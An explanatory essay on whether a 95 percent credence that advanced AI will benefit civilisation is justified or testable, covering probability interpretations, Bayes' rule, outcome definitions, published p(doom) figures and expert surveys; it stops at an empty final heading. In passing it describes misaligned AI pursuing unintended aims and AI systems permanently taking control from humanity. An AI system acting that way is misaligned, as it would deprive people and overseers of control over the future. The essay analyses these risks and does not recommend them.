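# Why 95 percent confidence that advanced AI will benefit civilisation is hard to justify or test

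## What it means to be 95 percent confident

Predictions about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often come as probabilities, and those given by AI researchers, company heads, philosophers and professional forecasters differ enormously. The best known is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster, though definitions vary. Much of the worry behind a high p(doom) concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may pursue those aims very competently.

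Other people are very confident of a good result. Suppose one of them gives a 95 percent probability that civilisation will end up better off for having built advanced AI. That claim still needs a date, a threshold and a comparison (better off than what?). But the percentage itself needs explaining first, because there will be only one outcome, and the most familiar way to understand a percentage is as how often something happens over many trials.

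### Frequencies and credences

On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion of cases. The logician John Venn, writing in 1876 about male and female births, held that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This reading suits births and insurance claims, but it suits one-off events badly. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then melts it down, the proportion of heads is either 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* include the 2020 presidential election and the American Civil War. The arrival of advanced AI is also a single case. On a strict frequency reading, the probability that it turns out to be beneficial is either 0 or 1, though nobody knows which, so it cannot be 95 percent.

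A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of a one-off event by placing it in a reference class, a set of past cases to compare it with. But every event belongs to many classes. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80. The survival rate differs among males, non-smokers and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and none of these rates is the single correct probability. Advanced AI is a new technology, a potential weapon and a possible rival to human intelligence, and the historical record is different for each of these classes.

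The other repair is to imagine the trial repeated forever and define the probability as the limit that the frequency would approach. The Italian mathematician De Finetti (1933) objected in *On the Probability Concept* that changing the first thousand or the first billion results in an infinite sequence does not change its limit, yet those early results are the only ones that matter to anybody. His example was infant mortality. If the death rate falls steadily toward zero over the generations, the limiting frequency of infant deaths is zero, and an insurer who used that figure to price this year's policies would charge too little. De Finetti thought that a forecast of such a limit was "subjective and incomprehensible at the same time". The objection is especially strong for AI because nobody can observe the century more than once, so a claim that 95 in 100 imaginary reruns would go well is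 an opinion rather than a count.

The remaining option is to treat the number as an opinion. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1, so 95 percent confidence is a credence of 0.95. Although a credence describes a state of mind, it need not be arbitrary, because it can fit the evidence well or badly.

*Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes someone who flips a coin and covers it before looking. The coin has already landed, so the 50 percent probability of heads reflects only that person's lack of knowledge. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. Uncertainty from chance variation in the world, such as when a radioactive atom will decay, is called aleatoric. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a twenty-sided die will not show a one has no reason to commission research, because the faces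 are known and study will not improve the forecast. Uncertainty about AI is mostly epistemic. People could find out, for instance, how hard it is to control very capable systems. Some real chance remains in elections, accidents and who happens to be in charge, but a person's credence about AI should still change when they learn something relevant.

### Credences as betting prices

The classic way to measure a credence, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s, uses bets. A person's credence in an event is the price, as a fraction of a dollar, at which they would either buy or sell a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that advanced AI will benefit civilisation should be willing to buy that ticket for 95 cents, and also to sell it for 95 cents and owe the dollar if AI does turn out to be beneficial.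 Many confident people would refuse one of these trades. Somebody who would pay at most 80 cents and would not sell for less than 97 has no single credence, and a range would describe their opinion better.

Bets on the fate of civilisation can misstate a person's confidence, because money is worthless to the bettor if everyone dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds that he could never have spent. Similarly, someone who pays 95 cents for a ticket that pays out if AI benefits civilisation will not miss the money if everyone is dead, so even a pessimist might pay a high price. A bet also needs somebody able to establish the result. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* describes a view on which a betting price reflects only the probability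 that the event happens *and* that somebody verifies it. The usual way round the first problem is to ask which price the person regards as fair to both sides, whether or not any money changes hands. This preserves the definition but makes a credence harder to observe.

The betting picture also requires probabilities to be consistent. Suppose the optimist, asked on another day for a p(doom), answers 10 percent. A bookmaker could sell this person a ticket that pays $1 if the beneficial outcome happens, for 95 cents, and another that pays $1 if doom happens, for 10 cents. The two outcomes cannot both happen, so the bookmaker collects $1.05 and pays out at most $1, and the optimist loses at least five cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that a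 Dutch book can always be made against betting prices that break the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no Dutch book can be made with a finite number of bets if the prices obey those rules.

The threat of a sure loss is a weak argument for coherent probabilities, because the optimist can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would give the same person a sure gain. The betting argument is more useful for diagnosing incoherence. Ramsey explained that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were worded, and someone who answers 95 percent when asked about benefits and 10 percent when asked about doom has exactly that problem. Anyone who is 95 percent confident of the beneficial outcome is therefore committed, perhaps without noticing, to a p(doom) of no more than 5 percent.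 In practice it should be lower still, because the same 5 percent has to cover every disappointing future in which people survive.

Coherence is easy to achieve, however. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.95 to advanced AI benefiting civilisation and 0.05 to it not doing so is coherent, but so is someone who assigns the reverse, so the betting argument favours neither view.

### Confidence intervals and significance tests

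Scientific papers often use 95 percent in two senses other than credence. The more confusing is the 95 percent confidence interval, a range that a researcher computes from data around an estimate, say from 0.72 to 2.88. The 95 percent describes how the method would perform if researchers used it repeatedly and all their assumptions held. About 95 in 100 of the intervals would then contain the true value, but any particular interval either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explicitly rejects the reading that the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in the computed range. To get a credence from the interval, a researcher must add an assumption about how plausible the various values were before the data came in.

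Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all false according to the study's answer key. About 2 percent rejected all six, and experience made practically no difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, but later studies found similar misunderstandings.

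By convention, a result is statistically significant when its P value is 0.05 or less. A P value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming that the tested hypothesis and everything else in the model are true. Greenland and colleagues stress that because the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true, it cannot also give the probability of that hypothesis. It is therefore an easy mistake to subtract 0.05 from one and claim 95 percent certainty.

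Both of these figures at least come from data and a stated procedure. The optimist's 95 percent about AI does not come from such a procedure, since nobody has drawn a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. It is only a credence, or degree of belief, although it is written in the same way as a laboratory result.

### Odds, and how much evidence 95 percent requires

The strength of the claim is easier to see in odds. A credence of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19:1. Moving from 90 to 95 percent confidence more than doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1.

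Odds are also the natural form for Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the statement is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves confidence in the statement unchanged.

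Someone who starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. For example, suppose there are 200 equally likely futures, 100 good and 100 bad, and the evidence appears in 95 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. Seeing the evidence rules out the 100 futures where it doesn't appear, and 95 of the remaining 100 are good.

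Someone who starts at 80 percent confidence has odds of 4 to 1. To reach 95 percent, or 19 to 1, they need evidence that is 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as likely to appear in a good future as in a bad one. Out of 200 possible futures, they start with 160 good and 40 bad. If the evidence appears in 95 percent of the good futures (152) and 20 percent of the bad ones (8), 160 futures remain, and 152 of them, or 95 percent, are good.

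| Starting credence | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95 percent | Highest possible probability of the evidence if the outcome is not beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 to 4 | 76 | 1.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 to 1 | 19 | 5.3 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 to 1 | 4.75 | 21 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 47 percent |

The last column follows because no probability exceeds 1. For a ratio of 19, the evidence can have a probability of at most 1 in 19 in the futures that go wrong. People who list encouraging signs rarely apply this demanding condition. Judging an encouraging sign requires asking how surprising that sign would be if AI were going to turn out badly.

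Hundreds of millions of people find today's AI products useful, which is only weak evidence that advanced AI will benefit civilisation. We would expect people to find them useful if the outcome will be good, but also in most scenarios where it will be bad, since a system that nobody wanted would not spread far enough to do great harm. If, to use made-up figures, the probability of seeing this evidence is 99 percent given a good outcome and 90 percent given a bad one, the evidence is 1.1 times as likely given a good outcome. A person who was 50 percent confident of a good outcome would then move to a little over 52 percent.

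Small ratios can produce a large one because they multiply. Five pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each give 32, which is more than the 19 needed. But this works only if each piece adds new information given the others. Five reports that all reflect one underlying fact, such as that current models mostly follow instructions, provide little more evidence than one report.

It is also hard to know how far evidence about today's AI applies to future systems. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has so far caused too few deaths to yield a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology when the worry is about future systems. Pessimists face the same problem. Someone who moves from 50 to 95 percent confidence in disaster has claimed a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of disaster, and alarming behaviour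 in a present-day model is also evidence about present-day models. Support for a ratio that large, in either direction, might come from expert opinion, explicit arguments, the history of earlier technologies or tests on existing systems, but it is not obvious in advance that any of these comes close to being strong enough.

### Lack of support and lack of a test

Critics of such numbers tend to treat two complaints as one. The first is that the person giving the number lacks good enough reasons for it, and the second is that nobody can check the number, whatever the reasons behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the first complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they charge that forecasters disguise speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They are writing about the probability of catastrophe, but the charge applies equally to a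 confident number for benefit.

A 95 percent credence can be well justified but impossible to test, or easy to test but unjustified. Suppose someone drops a fair twenty-sided die into deep water. The die's symmetry is excellent support for a credence of 0.95 that it did not land on a one, but no one will ever test that credence. Someone who knows nothing about football might announce a 95 percent chance of a home win on Saturday. The match will test that forecast within days, even though the person had no grounds for making it.

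Checking a probability usually means checking many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 95 in 100 of the things they give 95 percent do happen. This makes frequency relevant again, as a property of the forecaster's record. Calibration is why researchers have sought opinions on AI from superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. But accuracy takes more than calibration. Someone who says 50 percent to every question in a set where half the answers turn out to be yes is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be yes. Formal scoring rules therefore reward more than calibration.

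The outcome of a single forecast about AI provides very little evidence about whether the forecaster's confidence was justified. Suppose an optimist is 95 percent confident that advanced AI will benefit civilisation, and a more hesitant person is 60 percent confident. If AI is beneficial, the optimist will have given that outcome about 1.6 times the probability the other person did (95 ÷ 60), which is weak evidence of better judgement. If it is not, the hesitant person will have given that outcome 8 times the probability the optimist did (40 percent against 5), which is stronger evidence against the optimist. This evidence would also arrive late, and in the worst futures nobody would be left to assess it. The 95 percent figure may still be right, but its holder cannot expect the outcome to vindicate it and has to defend it now, using the reasons available.

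## What would count as a beneficial outcome

Someone who gives a 95 percent probability to advanced AI benefiting civilisation has barely described the event they are predicting. To define it, they have to say what the outcome would be better than, for whom, by how much and by what date, and who would judge.

The natural comparison is with a world without advanced AI, but we don't know what that world would be like. People there might cure diseases more slowly, or they might destroy civilisation in a nuclear war, in which case even a mediocre future with AI would count as a benefit. Another possible comparison is with the same technology built ten years later and with more care. Someone who expects AI to turn out better than no AI, but worse than this later version, could honestly answer either yes or no when asked whether building it is beneficial.

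"Civilisation" is also ambiguous. If AI made one person in a world of ten $100 richer and each of the others $5 poorer, total wealth would rise by $55, but nine of the ten people would be worse off. Civilisation might also include future generations and perhaps AI systems themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes possible futures in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions. If those minds can suffer, the outcome could be very bad overall even if humans do very well.

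A forecast that AI will benefit civilisation needs a date because the answer can change over time. Civilisation could grow richer for thirty years before a catastrophe, or recover after thirty years of upheaval. Without a deadline, an optimist can always answer bad news by saying the benefits are still to come.

The size of the improvement matters because some of it might have happened anyway. If incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without advanced AI, they would rise by 64 percent in 25 years. An optimist who requires only a 50 percent rise over that period would be crediting AI with ordinary growth.

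### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will ever happen but has no opinions about what is good. The question is clear if she could answer yes or no without asking what it means. She could say whether at least 8 billion people will be alive at the end of 2050, but before saying whether AI will benefit civilisation, she would have to ask for details such as what counts as a benefit.

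Even an observer who knew what will happen, and had a careful definition of "better off", would not know what would have happened without AI. We could imagine that she also sees alternative histories. The question would then have a definite answer, but no ordinary person could ever check it. We could instead compare the future with a fixed date in the past. That makes the claim checkable, but it is then no longer a claim that AI caused the improvement.

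Here are three versions of the claim that take the second route and pass the test:

1. On 31 December 2050, at least 8 billion people are alive, worldwide life expectancy is at least five years higher than in 2025, and the median person's income after inflation is at least double its 2025 level.
2. Everything in version 1 is true. In addition, governments order a trial shutdown of the ten AI systems using the most computing power in every year from 2045 to 2050, and the operators complete each shutdown within a day.
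3. In 2100, a polling organisation asks a random sample of 10,000 adults from around the world whether they would rather live in their own time or in 2025, and at least two-thirds choose their own time.

A rich dictatorship could satisfy version 1. Version 2 protects a kind of human control, but a happy and free world would fail it if governments stopped running the drills because nobody saw a need for them. Version 3 leaves the verdict to the people alive in 2100, who may have grown up with AI systems that shaped what they want. It also excludes anyone AI has killed by then.

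Version 2 cannot be more probable than version 1, because it adds a condition. Someone could coherently give version 1 a probability of 95 percent and version 2 only 60 percent. An optimist who has not chosen between them therefore has no single probability to defend. A question that passes the test has an answer, but people may still disagree about whether it is the right question.

### Why a p(doom) of 5 percent is not a 95 percent chance of benefit

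A low p(doom) can look like a high probability of benefit, but there is a missing step:

**probability of benefit = probability of avoiding doom × probability of benefit if humanity avoids doom**

A p(doom) of 5 percent implies a 95 percent probability of benefit only if every future without doom is beneficial. If three-quarters of them are, the probability is about 71 percent.

People could survive advanced AI and still end up worse off. Grey and Segerie count a permanent loss of human power and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks, alongside extinction. They also discuss societies that make today's moral views permanent, and people who depend on AI so heavily that they lose their own abilities. In one of their scenarios, people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything meaningful better than they can.

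Disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, may or may not involve deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, but says only that most people "could die" in that case.

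Humans could also lose control without an AI takeover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats". The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) guesses that if artificial general intelligence turns out badly, the cause will be a combination of many factors, a "death by 1,000 cuts". Forecasters who consider only extinction will miss such outcomes.

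The table shows made-up credences for two people who both give extinction a probability of 5 percent.

| Outcome by 2100 | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| People survive but permanently lose control to AI | 1% | 15% |
| People use AI to entrench a tyranny | 1% | 10% |
| Stagnation, or gains that don't outweigh the losses | 3% | 20% |
| Beneficial outcome | 90% | 50% |

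If "doom" means extinction, these two people have the same p(doom), even though one is far more hopeful than the other. If it also covers loss of control and tyranny, the first person's p(doom) becomes 7 percent and the second's becomes 30 percent, though neither has changed their mind. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

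Similarly, pessimism about AI's benefits does not imply a high p(doom). Someone could be 95 percent confident that AI will not benefit civilisation but give extinction a probability of only 5 percent, because they mostly expect stagnation or tyranny.

### What the public estimates measure

Nearly all the well-known numbers are estimates of doom, and they are hard to compare. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom. Some of these details also change as people repeat the numbers.

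In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the clearer estimates of the risk that AI kills everyone. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the company, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger agreed this could happen and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

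Hubinger's estimate is at least a 10 percent chance of extinction by about September 2036. But Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarised the researchers' warnings as being about "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. This is a big change, because if the risk were the same every month, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Hubinger is concerned about systems that do not exist yet, so even more of the risk would probably fall in the later years.

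The estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much less specific. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an event in September 2025, Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". The article explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Shendruk later defined it as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10–25 percent in a table of p(doom) values. Amodei's quoted words do not mention extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* read them more broadly, as covering badly misused AI and threats to the systems society depends on.

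Amodei's two figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may think middling outcomes are very unlikely. His 75 percent is a rare public estimate of the probability of the good outcome itself, and it is well below 95 percent.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given estimates of the existential threat from AI that seem to conflict. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2024 putting it at more than 50 percent, while Scribner reports a figure of 10–20 percent from August 2026. Hinton may not have become more hopeful in between, because a list on Sizzltek Wiki gives both figures and labels the higher one an "independent impression" and the lower one "all-things-considered". An independent impression is what a person believes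 from their own reading of the evidence, before adjusting for disagreement among informed people. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* adds that Hinton's number was for extinction within 30 years "if unregulated". A percentage alone doesn't show which of these questions Hinton was answering. Hinton told CNN in 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

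Elon Musk's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI is usually given as about 20 percent, though some lists have 10–30 percent, and the reports rarely include a deadline. In July 2025 he said that AI would "most likely" be good. The statements are compatible, but a 20 percent chance of disaster leaves at most an 80 percent chance of benefit.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk much lower. PauseAI's list gives LeCun's estimate as "less likely than an asteroid", and Scribner quotes LeCun calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Those are different upper limits, since nuclear war is much more likely than a civilisation-ending asteroid. Both are compatible with a 95 percent chance of benefit, but neither estimates that chance. The same is true of the p(doom) of zero that Sizzltek Wiki lists for the investor Marc Andreessen. Public statements of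 95 percent confidence in a good outcome are hard to trace to an original source. The extreme numbers that people state directly tend to be pessimistic, such as the 99.99 percent p(doom) that Scribner attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

An older estimate, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, comes closer to the optimist's number. In 2019 Shah gave a probability of about 90 percent that things would go well, and other people began citing Shah as an optimist. But the estimate covered only the danger that misaligned AI systems would work against humans and cause an existential catastrophe, and left out misuse. It also assumed no action from longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future and were doing much of the work on AI risk. Without that assumption, Shah put the risk at about 1 in 20, or a 95 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe,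 and called the number "very made up".

Shah later reflected that sudden jumps in AI capability might add about 4 percentage points to that risk. That would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95 to 91 percent and roughly halve the odds, from 19:1 to about 10:1. Even the original 95 percent could include futures in which people used obedient AI systems to set up a permanent dictatorship.

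### Who judges

A precise definition still has to reflect somebody's values, and people in the AI industry disagree about whether humans need to stay in charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the case that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself puts people at risk for no good reason. If AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, the argument goes, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical.

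Mills connected this view with Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps following values derived from humans. Mills also noted Amodei's view that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

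Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Amodei then denied wanting a handover. Castro reports that he called the suggestion "absurd" and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei also wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination in government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address the earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

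The distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, and it makes the public positions of Amodei and Altman look quite similar. But many important decisions fall between the two. An AI system that allocates donor organs is completing a medical task and also deciding who lives. One that distributes a country's income is doing much of what a government does. "Human control" therefore needs to be defined as carefully as "benefit". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes a related complaint from Amodei, who accuses competitors of repeating "slogans" about human control without building anything different.

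Suppose that by 2100 AI systems run the economy, the courts and the health service. Disease and war have almost disappeared, most people say they are happy, and nobody can vote the systems out. Someone who cares mainly about health and happiness would call this a great success. Someone who thinks self-government matters for its own sake would say that humanity had lost something essential. Musk has said that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, and people can disagree about whether humans who were well cared for in that way would have good lives.

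This disagreement can greatly change the probability of benefit. Two people might both give 60 percent to a prosperous future with humans in charge, 35 percent to an equally prosperous one with AI in charge, and 5 percent to bad outcomes. The one who counts both prosperous futures as beneficial is 95 percent confident in a beneficial outcome, while the one who insists on human control is 60 percent confident. Their predictions are the same, so they cannot decide which definition to use by gathering more evidence about what AI will do.

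## What surveys and expert panels report

Hubinger, Amodei and Hinton gave numbers for different events, so averaging them would make little sense. Surveys avoid part of that problem by asking many people the same question. But the result can still depend on whom researchers invite, how they word the question, how they reduce the answers to a single figure, and which of the people invited respond.

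Even the choice of average can make a big difference to a survey's result. Suppose five people give AI catastrophe probabilities of 1, 1, 5, 10 and 63 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, but the mean is 16 percent because the one high answer raises it. Most surveys report the median, which describes a typical respondent well but would stay at 5 percent even if the highest answer rose from 63 to 99.

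### Forecasts of catastrophe

Some of the most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

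| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To turn these estimates into an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who agreed with the median expert about both scenarios, thought them equally likely and ruled out anything in between would give a 6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. If they were instead 90 percent sure of rapid progress, they would give about 9 percent.

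A world in which AI had killed a tenth of humanity would hardly count as beneficial. Anyone who accepts the 10 percent estimate for that outcome can therefore be at most 90 percent confident of benefit by 2100 if progress is rapid. The slow scenario allows higher confidence, but an AI that only assists human workers is not really the advanced AI the optimist means.

The experts don't seem to expect AI to offset its own dangers by preventing other disasters. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and experts typically attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, they attributed about 30 percent of the total to AI. Since the AI risk in that scenario was 2 percent, the total would be around 7 percent, although dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate.

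The forecasters thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. They most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors introduced by AI into critical infrastructure. AI could cause an event of this size and still be beneficial overall, just as few people consider aviation a mistake even though some crashes have killed more than 50 people.

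The political forecasts matter more for the 95 percent claim. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that five or more will be. Those who expected the most democratic backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The catastrophe question does not cover this kind of harm.

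Another panel was much more pessimistic about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They still put five risks above 10 percent when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical measures to reduce the risks.

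These answers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. The LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that the first big harm event, if one came at all, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16 percent by then. But the Delphi risks overlap, and they include inequality and environmental harm, which could cost $100 billion gradually without any single event. The two panels may therefore disagree mainly about what counts as a catastrophe.

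### Forecasts of benefits

LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of large health gains. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Life expectancy in the United States, now 79, is forecast to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

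If progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich countries' economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. Developing economies would gain less, with growth staying close to 6 percent. Some forecasters worried that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Many also doubted that AI-discovered drugs would quickly reduce deaths from disease, because weak health systems and poverty keep those deaths high.

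People already value AI. The panel estimated the mean amount of money American chatbot users would need to give it up for a month. The median expert put this at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Some forecasters pointed out that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the mean.

The forecasters did not expect all this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advanced, and none was above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average. Whether these forecasts describe a beneficial outcome therefore depends on whether benefit is measured by health and income or by life satisfaction.

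Such forecasts are mostly middle estimates, so they don't show that experts are confident AI will be beneficial. An expert whose middle estimate for life expectancy is 95 years thinks the true figure is as likely to fall below 95 as to exceed it. The forecasts also don't give the probability that the gains in health and wealth will arrive together, or that they will outweigh whatever people lose. Experts forecast the largest gains in the rapid scenario, where the median expert sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100.

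### What AI researchers have said

An older survey came closer to asking about the optimist's event directly. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity:

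1. extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
2. on balance good
3. more or less neutral
4. on balance bad
5. extremely bad, such as human extinction

Of those who answered, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This requires much less confidence than 95 percent, because somebody who gives 45 percent to good outcomes, 25 percent to neutral ones and 30 percent to bad ones would also be in this group. Nearly half of these net optimists (48 percent), or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

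These figures limit how many researchers could have been 95 percent confident of a good outcome. Among all respondents, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, so at most 62 percent could have given the two good categories a combined 95 percent. The real share is probably far smaller, because another 20 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance but less than 10. Those respondents could have reached 95 percent only by giving exactly 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes and nothing to neutral or mildly bad ones.

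Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey with the same categories, in which the median probabilities were 20 percent for extremely good and 27 percent for on balance good. Medians don't add up exactly, but the sum of 47 percent is far below 95 percent. In the 2023 survey, the median for extremely good outcomes was 10 percent.

Forecasts in this field can change a lot in three years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Katja Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts, which runs the survey, mentions a 2024 edition, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon".

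In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which rate of progress would make them most optimistic, only 35 percent chose a slower one. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase may not show that researchers changed their minds. Wanting to slow down also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks it is that AI will be beneficial. Someone who is 95 percent confident that it will be might still want to go slower if they thought that would raise the chance to 98 percent.

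### How wording changes the answer

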